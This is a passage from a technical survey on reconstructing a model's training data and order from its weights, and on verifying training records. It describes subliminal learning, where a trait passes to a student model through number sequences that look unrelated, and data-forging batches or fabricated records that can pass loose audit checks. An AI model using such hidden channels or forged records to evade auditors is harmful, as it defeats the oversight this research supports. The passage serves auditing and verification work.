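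The trained readout has the lowest average error on both models. On BERT, it is more accurate by a wide margin for news topics and review ratings, while membership inference is more accurate on the other two datasets. On GPT-2, each of these methods is also more accurate on two datasets.

### Why an invented path beat the real one

Surprisingly, WARP gives better estimates from an invented path than from checkpoints saved during the real fine-tuning. This shows a weakness in the two readouts that Huang and colleagues tested, because the real checkpoints can't contain less information. Someone who has them also has both endpoints, and could ignore everything in between and draw the straight line. An ideal readout would therefore do at least as well with the real checkpoints.

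Their explanation is that in real training, random batches and changes in the learning rate make the alignment scores jump from one checkpoint to the next, while scores along a straight line change smoothly. The trained readout also had only 32 mixtures to learn from, each described by 45 to 150 numbers, which is very little data for separating a pattern from noise.

The way WARP defines the direction v probably makes matters worse. On a straight line, v has the same direction at every point, so all 15 columns measure how well the samples match the whole weight difference. On a real path, v covers only the training that remains. In the earlier two-weight example, u moved about 1.5 times as far as the other weight over the whole run. After five of the ten steps, however, u had almost stopped, and its remaining movement was only about an eighth as large as the other weight's. Similarly, the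 column for a late checkpoint in a real run compares the samples with the last few updates, which depend partly on which examples happened to come last. The softmax readout counts these late columns as much as the early ones. On BERT, the readout's error with real checkpoints was 0.214, slightly worse than the 0.204 from picking a mixture at random.

The quality of the path also doesn't easily explain some of the other results. Huang and colleagues tried spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the arc and the straight line should nearly coincide, yet the trained readout's error on BERT rose from 0.047 with the line to 0.130 with the arc. Real checkpoints also sometimes gave a lower error than the straight line. With the softmax readout on GPT-2, the error for news topics was 0.152 with real checkpoints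 and 0.185 with the line.

Dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples, offers a precedent. In *Towards Stable and Storage-efficient Dataset Distillation*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that artificial images could match a straight path through weight space more quickly and steadily than a real training path, though final accuracy improved in only some of their tests.

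### Domains, training settings and scale

WARP can only divide the data among the domains on the observer's list. Both readouts force the shares to add up to 1, so if a developer also used a domain that isn't on the list, such as legal documents, its share would be spread over the listed domains. In the experiments, the list was always complete, and the samples came from the same datasets as the training data. An observer of a published model would have to guess the domains and find similar texts elsewhere.

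The observer may also not know how long the developer trained. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on news topics after 9, 12 and 18 passes through the data. The trained readout's error stayed between 0.124 and 0.147, well below the 0.179 from guessing equal shares. The softmax readout's error rose from 0.175 to 0.183 and then 0.193, so it was worse than guessing equal shares after 12 and 18 passes.

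BERT and GPT-2 small are tiny by current standards, with a little over 100 million weights each. Developers fine-tune large models in several stages on dozens of kinds of data, and often finish with training that rewards preferred answers instead of imitating text. The weight difference between a published base model and its chat version covers all these stages. Huang and colleagues leave open whether a straight line is still useful when the path combines such different kinds of training.

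## What a finished model shows about the order of its training data

The final weights of a model contain a small trace of the order of its training data, because each update changes the next gradient. If each batch's gradient were the same wherever the batch came in the run, the order would leave no trace, because the weight difference between checkpoints would be the same sum in any order. Knowing how much news, code or fiction a model trained on doesn't reveal when it trained on each.

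### Why order leaves a trace

Take one SGD step on batch A and one on batch B, starting from θ₀. Let g_A and g_B be the two gradients at θ₀, and let H_A and H_B be the curvature matrices, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. The step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. This changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A, so the second step ends at

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

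Starting with B gives the same expression, except that the last term is η²H_A g_B. The two results therefore differ by

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that the error in this formula shrinks at least as fast as η³ if the curvature changes smoothly near the start.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss on A is ½θ² and the loss on B is (θ − 1)². The gradients, θ and 2(θ − 1), both equal 2 at the start, so the first step leads to 1.8 in either order. Training on A and then B gives 1.8 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.64, while training on B and then A gives 1.8 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.62. The curvatures are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the formula gives 0.01 × (2 × 2 − 1 × 2) = 0.02, which is exactly the difference. This difference is about 5% of the weight's total movement, and halving the learning rate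 would roughly halve that share.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a model fits recent data better. In the example, 1.62 has a lower loss than 1.64 on both batches, so the model fits B better when B comes first. Only experiments can show whether language models fit recent text better.

*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that with momentum or AdamW, swapping two batches can change the final model in proportion to η instead of η². Earlier gradients count for more because of the optimizer's running average. In one 16-step AdamW calculation, the first gradient has a total weight of 0.815 and the last has 0.100. In a long run, only the order of the most recent batches has this larger effect, because the optimizer has already applied almost all of each older gradient.

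Random shuffling also weakens the trace. Every pair of batches contributes a term like H_B g_A, and LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that under shuffling these terms point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. In a consistent order, they can add up. LeDoux trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible inputs. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy on new inputs, while reshuffling the same examples led to 0.30%. The successful network represented numbers with waves whose base frequency matched the pattern of the ordering, so in this case the finished network contained information about the order. Language-model developers usually shuffle their data, and their models contain much fainter traces.

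### Telling two orders apart from the weights

*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) tested whether an observer could detect the swap term in language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model took one SGD step on each of two kinds of text, such as code and news, in both orders. The observer had the starting weights, text from both sources and the two resulting models, but didn't know which model came from which order. The observer calculated H_B g_A − H_A g_B and checked whether the difference between the models pointed along it or against it. This identified the order correctly in 66 of 72 cases, where guessing would get about 36.

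Given only one of the two resulting models, the test was right 78% of the time on one language model and no better than chance on the other three. The one-weight example shows why it can fail. Without the swap term, both orders would end at 1.6. They actually end at 1.64 and 1.62, both above 1.6, so the direction of the deviation doesn't reveal which order was used. An observer with the exact batches could instead run both orders and see which one reaches the known weights, but with ten batches there are more than 3.6 million possible orders.

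The trace also faded quickly. Sweeney trained both versions of one model on the same 16 further batches. In the runs that started with a detectable trace, a median of 7% of it remained afterward. The difference was still in the right direction in 13 of 20 runs, barely more than the ten expected by chance.

### Testing a model against a known order

A much longer-lasting trace appears in the probabilities that a model gives to its training texts. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use it to help a developer show that someone else's model descends from their own. The developer knows the order of the original training data and does the following:

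1. Sample short sequences from the data and note the step at which the original run used each one.
2. Calculate each sequence's log-likelihood (the logarithm of its probability) under the suspect model, and subtract its log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model. This reduces the variation that arises because some texts are easier to predict than others.
3. Rank the sequences by this difference and by training step, and calculate the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the two rankings agree.

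If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect model is unrelated, the expected correlation is zero. The test gives a p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would produce a correlation at least as large as the observed one. A positive correlation means that the model tends to assign higher probability to text from later in the run.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs large samples. The test's strength grows with the correlation times the square root of the number of sequences. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard error from zero with 10,000 sequences and ten standard errors from zero with a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for most Pythia models, and 1 to 5 million for the OLMo models. Across more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of these models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

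The test can also distinguish between candidate orders. The model pythia-2.8b-deduped showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated dataset named in its documentation. It matched the order of the original dataset with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so its publishers probably mislabelled the model.

Further training weakens the signal, but p-values alone don't show by how much, because the tests used different numbers of sequences. The last column converts them into approximate correlations, assuming 64-token sequences throughout:

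| Model and order tested | Training after that part of the run | Tokens tested | p-value | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, first 70,000 steps | 70,000 steps | 2.6 million | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | about 0.09 |
| OLMo 7B, first pass through the data | 544 billion tokens | 64 million | below 10⁻¹⁰ | at least 0.006 |
| OLMo-1.7 7B, first pass through the data | 2.3 trillion tokens | 256 million | below 10⁻⁴ | at least 0.002 |

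The models and reference models also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of further training. For a cleaner test, Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a model with 3 million weights on the same 50,000 children's stories for ten passes, reshuffling them each time. The model's likelihoods generally correlated with the order of the stories in the last four or five passes, and in some earlier ones. In OLMo 7B, sequences from the second pass gave a stronger signal than the same number of sequences from the first.

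The deduplicated 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model went through its data about one and a half times, and the order of the first pass was clearer (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁷³) than the order of the second (p ≈ 10⁻³⁸). The partial second pass covers a shorter stretch of training, so its texts differ less in how long ago they were used, which may explain the weaker correlation.

The signal is much harder to find in text that a model writes. Kuditipudi and colleagues searched Pythia's output for phrases that matched particular training batches. The order they tested ended at step 100,000. With 19.2 million tokens of output, the median p-value was 0.0003 for the checkpoint at that step and 0.29 after another 43,000 steps of training.

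### Recency in a model's activations

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for traces of training order in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about one group after another, with five passes through each. Then they asked the model about the aliases in a form it hadn't seen in training, such as "What does <alias> mean?", and averaged the activations for each group.

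The six averages lay in training order along the direction from the first group's average to the last group's. The earlier groups were in the right order even along the direction from group 5 to group 6, but some groups were out of order along directions between the oldest neighbouring groups, such as 1 and 2.

The averages hide a lot of overlap between individual people. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, on 80% of the people in two groups and tested it on the rest. It distinguished the first group from the sixth with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It was less accurate for neighbouring groups, especially older ones. In a version with two stages, further fine-tuning taught the model itself to name the correct stage for about 80% of new aliases.

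After the six-stage model trained for 30 more passes on all the groups mixed together, probe accuracy for the first and last groups fell to about 63%, but the six averages were still in the original order. Recency alone can't explain this, because by then the model had seen every group equally recently.

The direction also reflects how much the model trained on each group. Training on a group for fifteen passes instead of five moved it further towards the "recent" end. Repeating an old group moved it to that end, sometimes reversing the order of the groups in between. An observer who doesn't know about the repetition would therefore be wrong about the order in which the groups first appeared.

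The signal is much weaker for individual training examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes could identify which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased this signal.

### Conflicting results on memorization

In an earlier study, *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) concluded that training order has little impact on memorization. They gave their models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted how many sequences in each batch the models continued exactly for the next 32. If memorized sequences occur at random and at a constant rate throughout the run, these counts follow a Poisson distribution. The counts for the model with 12 billion weights fitted this distribution very well.

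In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), Lesci, Meister and colleagues found an effect of order in the same family of models. They measured how much training on a text raised its log-likelihood by comparing it with texts the model had never seen. If a text's log-likelihood rises by 15 between the checkpoint before the model trains on it and a later one, while that of unseen texts rises by 10, training on the text accounts for the difference of 5.

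Lesci and colleagues applied this method to about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 unseen ones, using checkpoints from the first pass through the deduplicated data. Training on a text raised its likelihood most while the learning rate was high, but much of this gain had disappeared by the end of the pass. Texts from the last steps kept the largest gain. They suggest that large updates overwrite more of the earlier information than the small updates near the end do.

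Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistics. The exact-copy test misses small changes. If training raises the probability of the correct next word from 0.2 to 0.3 but another word stays at 0.4, the log-likelihood of the text goes up, but the model still produces the wrong word and fails the test. A model can also pass the test on text that is easy to predict without memorization, such as a standard licence, and the position of such text in the training run may hardly matter.

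The Poisson fit is also a weak test for a gradual trend. Suppose batches contain five memorized sequences on average, and the rate rises steadily from 4.5 at the start of training to 5.5 at the end. The variance of the counts would be 5.08 instead of 5, a change almost invisible in a plot of their distribution. But the average would rise from 4.75 per batch in the first half of the run to 5.25 in the second. Pythia's training data makes roughly 286,000 batches of 512 sequences, the size used in the plots, so the difference between the halves would be about 60 times its standard error. A good Poisson fit therefore rules out large swings in memorization but not a modest recency effect. The small correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues found in Pythia are compatible with both studies.

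Controlled insertions give more direct evidence that models forget texts. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted chosen texts at different phases of training in six models with a billion weights each, and found that the models could forget texts that didn't appear again.

*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites a study by Leybzon and Kervadec that found more memorization early and late in training than in the middle, so memorization doesn't always increase steadily towards the end. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), models stopped reproducing some email addresses, then reproduced them again after training on text that overlapped with them. A memorized address may therefore reflect a recent batch that didn't contain it in full.

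### From a correlation to an order

Even the strongest correlations are of very little use for estimating when a model saw any one text. With a correlation of 0.1, texts one standard deviation above average in likelihood come only about 3% of the run later than typical texts on average, and individual texts with that likelihood are still spread over almost the whole run. Averaging over thousands of texts can show that one large group probably came later than another, but not which texts shared a batch.

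Neither method recovers any of the updates, and both also need information about the order in advance. Kuditipudi and colleagues test a complete order that the developer already has. Krasheninnikov and colleagues train their probes on people whose stage they know, and get a ranking of a few stages. They suggest that an observer might fine-tune a model in stages the observer chooses and use the resulting direction to rank the model's older data, but they have not tested this.

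A list of candidate orders could change this. If the observer has the exact dataset and the developer's shuffling program, and the only unknown is a 32-bit random seed, they could calculate the likelihoods once and compare them with the order from each of the 4.3 billion possible seeds. A p-value of 10⁻²⁰ would still be convincing after that many comparisons. The observer would then have the full order, and with the starting state and training settings they could rerun the training to get the updates.

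## Why different data and different paths can produce the same weight change

A training history can be ambiguous in three ways. Two batches can have the same gradient, so even a checkpoint after every step doesn't show which of them the run used. Two sequences of updates can have the same sum, as in the earlier one-weight example, so the endpoints alone don't determine the path. More checkpoints reduce this second ambiguity because they show the sum of the updates over shorter stretches. Finally, two datasets can produce models that behave almost alike even though their weights differ.

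### A single example usually has its own gradient

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a fully connected classifier with biases, two batches of one example each can produce the same gradient only if they contain the same example with the same label. Dividing the first layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the input, as in gradient inversion. The label comes from the last layer, where the weight gradient determines the features that the layer received, and those features determine the predicted probabilities. The bias gradient there is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, so subtracting it from the probabilities gives the label.

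The proof assumes that at least one first-layer neuron has a non-zero gradient. In a ReLU network, an example can leave every first-layer neuron at zero. All such examples with the same label have exactly the same gradient, however different they look.

Whether different examples can produce the same weight change also depends on whether the model has a bias. A linear model without one multiplies its input x by a weight w. For a target y and the loss ½(wx − y)², the gradient is (wx − y)x. If w is 1, an input of 1 with a target of 0 gives a gradient of 1, and so does an input of 2 with a target of 1.5. Adding a bias would distinguish these examples, because the bias's gradient is the prediction error, which is 1 for the first example and 0.5 for the second. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) shows that in linear regression without a bias, the examples that produce the same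 gradient as a given example lie along curves, and that with a bias, only the original example produces its gradient, as long as that gradient isn't zero.

### Batches with equal gradients

With more than one example, a change to one can cancel a change to another. Suppose a single neuron adds its two inputs together, and the loss is half the squared error. The batch contains the input (3, 4) with a target of 5 and the input (4, 3) with a target of 6. Both outputs are 7, so the errors are 2 and 1. Now replace the inputs with (2, 5) and (6, 1) and keep the targets. The outputs are still 7, and the errors are still 2 and 1. The gradient for each weight is the sum of error times input:

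| Gradient for | Original batch | Alternative batch |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 2 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 10 |
| Second weight | 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11 | 2 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 11 |
| Bias | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Training therefore takes exactly the same step on either batch.

Suliman and colleagues prove a general version for fully connected networks of any depth. Let d be the number of inputs, b the number of examples in the batch and d₁ the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. If

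db > d₁(d + b)

then infinitely many other batches with the same labels have the same gradient. The proof looks for a change to the whole batch, with one number for every input of every example, that meets two conditions:

- **The first layer's values stay the same.** If no first-layer neuron changes its value on any example, nothing changes in the later layers either, so the predictions, the errors and all the later gradients stay the same. This takes d₁b equations, one for each neuron and example.
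- **The changes cancel in the first layer's gradient.** Multiplied by the error signals of their examples, the changes must add up to zero for every first-layer weight. This takes d₁d equations.

All these equations are linear, with zero on the right-hand side. The change has db unknowns. If db is greater than the number of equations, a non-zero solution must exist, and every multiple of it is also a solution.

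A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, so a batch of 64 has 50,176 unknowns. Each first-layer neuron adds 784 + 64 = 848 equations, so the condition holds for up to 59 neurons. The condition is stricter than necessary because some of the equations repeat information in the others. When the repeats are excluded, alternative batches exist whenever d₁ is smaller than both d and b, and they form a space of at least (d − d₁)(b − d₁) dimensions. With 59 neurons, that is 3,625 dimensions. For the two-input neuron above, db and d₁(d + b) are both 4, so the published condition fails, but an alternative batch still exists.

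The theorem doesn't apply to the many networks whose first layer is wider than the batch. This way of constructing an alternative may fail for them, but that doesn't make their batches identifiable.

Two batches that have the same gradient before a step will generally have different gradients after it, because the weights have changed. If the run reuses the same examples later, an observer with all the checkpoints gets a second set of equations, which may rule out the alternative batch. A run that uses each example only once doesn't provide these extra equations.

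### Why the alternatives need not be real images

The theorem allows inputs to be any real numbers, but pixel values in a stored photograph must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. A tiny change to the batch keeps mid-grey pixels within that range but may push black pixels below 0, and rounding to whole values removes the change. A larger change must give every pixel an allowed value while still satisfying all the equations.

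For a network with eight hidden neurons, Suliman and colleagues constructed an alternative to a batch of 32 handwritten digits. The two batches' gradients differed by only about 10⁻⁷, but the construction does not guarantee that pixel values stay within the allowed range. They also show that in a network without a hidden layer, the labels can change along with the images if a label can be any list of real numbers rather than a single class. They know of no efficient way to find an alternative that is a valid batch, and they conjecture that the task may be computationally infeasible.

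With very small images, they could try every possible batch. Each image had four pixels and belonged to one of three classes. The largest search, with six brightness levels and two images per batch, covered about 7.6 million batches and found no match for the target's gradient. Smaller searches, with up to five images per batch, found none either. This is weak evidence about real networks. Each search had a single target batch, and one of the two models had ten hidden neurons for four pixels, so the theorem did not guarantee alternative batches for that model.

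Text restricts the alternatives even more, because every position must hold one of a finite list of tokens.

If two people supply identical examples, a trainer can always swap one for the other without changing the resulting weights. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) use such cases to question how companies could show that a model has "unlearned" someone's data. They argue that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights, so the weights alone can't prove that a particular example was absent. In their view, an auditor has to inspect the training procedure itself.

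### How much room near matches have

Rounding and hardware noise blur every gradient a little, so near matches matter as well as exact ones. Dixit and colleagues calculate how much of the space of possible examples comes within a distance ε of a given gradient. For linear regression with d inputs, they consider all examples whose inputs lie in a ball of radius R and whose targets lie between −R and R. If the given gradient isn't zero, the matching share of this region is at most

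(d / (d − 1)) · (ε / R²)

For small ε, a tighter bound holds, and it shrinks in proportion to εᵈ. With ten inputs (d = 10), halving ε divides the bound by 1,024. Similar bounds hold for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, but they include extra factors, one of which counts the possible patterns of active neurons.

For smooth losses in general, the matching volume is at most C·ε^((d − r)/2), where r is the largest number of independent directions in which an example can change while its gradient barely changes. If r is 0, every change in the example changes the gradient, and the bound shrinks fastest as ε decreases. For linear regression, r is 2.

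The constant C is very large for inputs of realistic size. Let γ be the smallest sensitivity that counts as a response, and let L be an upper bound on how quickly the sensitivity changes from one example to another. With 784 inputs and r = 0, the formula gives a volume smaller than the whole region only when ε is below about 0.000075·γ²/L, so it rules out nothing for looser matches.

These results don't contradict the theorem about batches, because a set can contain infinitely many points and still have no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. In the example with 59 neurons, the known alternatives fill 3,625 of the space's 50,176 dimensions.

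The bounds also get looser for larger batches. If someone replaces m examples, each made up of d numbers, and the model has n weights, then the examples can change in at least md − n independent directions with no first-order effect on the gradient. A single example in a batch of B contributes only 1/B of the average gradient, so its replacement's gradient can be off by B times as much for the same error in the average.

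A tiny volume means that a random example is unlikely to match, though someone can still construct a match by solving the equations directly. To turn volumes into probabilities, Dixit and colleagues assume that the data have a smoothly varying density. But real collections contain clusters of near-duplicates, where the density has sharp peaks and the bound becomes weak.

Two large random batches from one source also have nearly equal gradients, because the average gradient of many random examples is close to the average over the whole source. If individual gradients typically differ from the mean by 1, the average gradients of two batches of 100 differ by about 0.14, and those of two batches of 10,000 by about 0.014. Suliman and colleagues cite a theorem by Thudi and colleagues that, for any fixed tolerance above zero, the probability that the two gradients match to within that tolerance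 approaches 1 as the batches grow.

### Different sequences with the same sum

Even if every batch produced a different gradient, the two checkpoints would determine only the sum of the updates between them. Requiring each update to come from a real batch rules out most sequences with that sum, but not necessarily all.

If a training run is long compared with the size of the model, many different histories must end at the same weights. Suppose the starting state and the settings are fixed, so that each training text leads to one final file. A file of one billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible versions, while one trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 2 to the power of 15.6 trillion different texts. On average, a huge number of texts therefore lead to each file. Most of these texts are gibberish, but even if real text carries 3 bits of information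 per token, one trillion tokens carry 3 trillion bits, far more than the 16 billion the file can hold. This argument doesn't show that the same is true of a short fine-tuning run, whose data may take up much less space than the weights.

Different paths can also merge. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, small steps on the same data bring two runs closer together. In the earlier one-weight model, 100 steps leave less than 0.003% of the gap between them, which is usually too little to show in 16-bit weights. Dixit and colleagues prove a related result for bowl-shaped losses. They replace one example with another throughout a run and assume that the two examples' gradients remain close enough whenever the example comes up again. The final weights then differ by less than the difference between those gradients at the first step.

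Near a ridge in the loss, changing one training example can greatly change the final weight. In another of the paper's examples, a model with one weight starts almost exactly between two valleys. Changing the first of 20 training examples from −0.5 to 0.2 sends the weight to 2 instead of −2. The final weight therefore contains information about the first example that a bowl-shaped loss would have nearly erased. How well two endpoints narrow down the training history depends on the shape of the loss as well as the number of steps.

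### A few synthetic images in place of many real steps

Data can have much the same effect on a model without producing identical weights, as SELECT's substitute texts did. Dataset distillation takes this much further. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, first train many networks on real images and save a checkpoint after every epoch. They then look for a small set of synthetic images that moves a network along the same route:

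1. Pick one of the saved checkpoints, θ_start, and a later one from the same run, θ_later.
2. Train a copy of the network from θ_start for a small number of steps on the synthetic images, ending at θ̂.
3. Calculate |θ̂ − θ_later|² / |θ_start − θ_later|². The result is 0 if the copy lands exactly on the later checkpoint, and 1 if it ends as far away as it began.
4. Differentiate through the simulated steps, adjust the pixels and the learning rate to reduce this number, and repeat with other checkpoints.

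A few dozen training steps on synthetic images can replace several hundred steps on real ones. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, new networks trained on ten synthetic images (one per class) reached 46.3% accuracy. They reached 71.6% with 500 synthetic images and 84.8% with the full dataset.

The replay attack SimuDy solves almost the same mathematical problem as dataset distillation, but its goal is to recover the original images. Distilled images can move a network's weights in the right direction from many different checkpoints without matching any real photograph. But the accuracy figures show that they are far from equivalent to the real data. Ten images reproduce part of the training trajectory, and someone who required a very close match to the final weights could reject many such substitutes.

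### Unrelated data and a shared starting point

The data can even be unrelated to the behaviour that training on it produces. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the model that wrote the numbers and the model trained on them came from different base models.

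Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for teachers that have themselves changed by a small training step. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's new outputs, using half the squared error, its weights move by about

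ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this movement with Δ is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

The student doesn't necessarily move in the same direction as the teacher, however. Suppose the model has two weights and one output, and the teacher moved only the first weight, so Δ = (1, 0). An input with J = (1, 2) moves the student in the direction (1, 2), changing the second weight more than the first. An input with J = (1, −2) moves it in the direction (1, −2). The two steps add up to (2, 0), which is in the teacher's direction. A varied set of inputs can therefore reproduce the direction of the teacher's change even if none of them is related to the teacher's training data.

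Cloud and colleagues trained a small image classifier, the teacher, on handwritten digits. They then trained a second classifier, the student, only on noise images, to copy extra outputs of the teacher that didn't stand for any digit. The student classified over half of real test digits correctly, but only if it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

This creates a problem for methods that compare candidate texts with a weight difference. The student's weights may have moved in the direction that training on texts about owls would move them, even though the student trained only on numbers. The numbers come from the teacher and contain traces of its weights, but someone reading them would see no connection to owls.

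### What a record of checkpoints proves

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a protocol that lets a developer show that they did the work of training a model:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, the settings and a cryptographic fingerprint of the data.
2. The verifier tests whether the initial weights look like a fresh random draw. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
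3. The verifier picks the intervals with the largest weight changes in each epoch and reruns them from the saved checkpoints.
4. The record passes if every rerun ends within a distance δ of the next saved checkpoint.

The test of the initial weights is sensitive. In a 20-layer image classifier, at least one layer looked statistically different from a fresh random initialization after an average of seven training steps, when the model was still barely better than guessing.

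Jia and colleagues acknowledge that many sequences can lead from the same start to the same end. Their protocol relies on the difficulty of finding another one, which they argue takes at least as much work as training. That supports a developer's claim to have done the work, but an auditor who wants to know which data the developer used needs more. Thudi and colleagues point out that a successful rerun shows only that a step is plausible, since any batch whose update ends within δ of the checkpoint would also pass. Researchers have also fabricated records that passed loosely set checks.

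### How closely a rerun matches the original

The tolerance δ is needed because the same calculation can give slightly different results. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding 0.008 once gives 1.01. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and their software often chooses the order by timing several options just before the calculation, which is called auto-tuning.

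These small errors build up over a run. Jia and colleagues trained a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same initial weights and the same batches. They divided the distance between the two results by the distance between two independently trained models. The ratio was 0.955, so the rerun ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would have. When they reran single steps from saved checkpoints, the largest error was about 0.001. A verifier therefore needs checkpoints close enough together to keep the noise small. In this experiment, saving once per epoch kept the error well below 0.955.

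Forcing the software to use a fixed order reduced the error for the full run only to 0.569. Exact reruns are possible in some set-ups, as *ReplayAudit* showed for fine-tuning. Suliman and colleagues got zero error on a small classifier when they turned off auto-tuning and reran each step on the same type of graphics processor. When they used a different type, the error was about 10⁻⁶, larger than with auto-tuning on.

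They also measured how the error of a single step depends on the number format. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the distance between the original and rerun weights never exceeded about 10⁻⁶. Training that mixes in 16-bit numbers was less precise, especially with bfloat16, a format that keeps fewer digits than float16:

| Model and data | Largest error, float16 | Largest error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
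| Small image network, handwritten digits | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Larger image network, CIFAR-10 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fully connected network, tabular data | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported |

Suliman and colleagues then compared this noise with the error from substituting other training examples. Replacing a whole batch produced an error in the weights at least 10,000 times the largest rerun error with 32-bit numbers or float16, and about 100 times with bfloat16. A well-chosen tolerance would easily detect such a substitution.

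Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was much harder to detect. With bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. In other settings, it ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the noise, depending on the example and the stage of training. The model's loss on the example explains much of this range. An example that the model already predicts well has a tiny gradient, so swapping it for almost any other well-predicted example barely changes the weight update, and the records give little information about which one was used.

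Choosing the error limit δ remains difficult. A verifier who measures an error of 10⁻⁸ on their own machine and uses it as the limit would reject an honest developer whose different hardware produces an error of 10⁻⁶. Raising the limit avoids this but makes the verifier accept more substitutes.

### Tying the record to one dataset

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. A record must be faithful, meaning that the claimed training really produced the checkpoints. It must also be unique, meaning that even with a lot of computing time, the developer can't find a second dataset that would lead to the same weights through honest training.

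Different data can produce the same weight change, so to show which data they used, the developer has to commit to it before training. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short code that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the file changes. The developer hashes every example, combines the codes with a 32-bit number of their choice, and hashes the result to get a random seed. This seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the examples. A verifier with the data, or just the hashes, can recalculate the seed and check that the run used it.

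This makes equal-gradient batches much less useful to a dishonest developer. Such a batch matches the original's gradient only at a particular set of weights. Swapping in even one of its examples changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the entire data order, so the new dataset would have to reach the same checkpoints through a completely different run. Choi and colleagues argue that finding such a dataset is computationally infeasible, but they don't prove it. Their statistical check tests only whether each example belongs to the interval between checkpoints that the record claims, so it can't verify the exact order.

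That check relies on models' tendency to fit text they recently trained on better than other text. Choi and colleagues subtract the loss on an example from the average loss on text the developer held back from training. The difference usually rises most between the checkpoints just before and just after the model trains on the example, then slowly declines. They found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and in published Pythia models. Weights on a straight line between two real checkpoints don't show it, so the pattern offers a way to distinguish a surrogate path from real training.

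The same effect can put an upper limit on the share of the claimed data that the developer skipped. The 10% of held-back texts that improved least over an interval define a low range of improvement. Any claimed examples the developer skipped should behave like held-back text, so about a tenth of them should fall in that range. If only 2% of all the claimed examples fall there, the developer can have skipped at most about 20%. In experiments that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the examples, this test distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training, using 1% of the data.

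Choi and colleagues also rerun suspicious intervals. Instead of a raw distance, they use one that takes the length of the interval into account:

error = |θ̂ − θ_end| / ½(|θ̂ − θ_start| + |θ_end − θ_start|)

θ_start and θ_end are the two saved checkpoints, and θ̂ is the weights at the end of the rerun. If the original run and the rerun both move the weights by 10 and end 0.2 apart, the error is 0.2/10 = 0.02.

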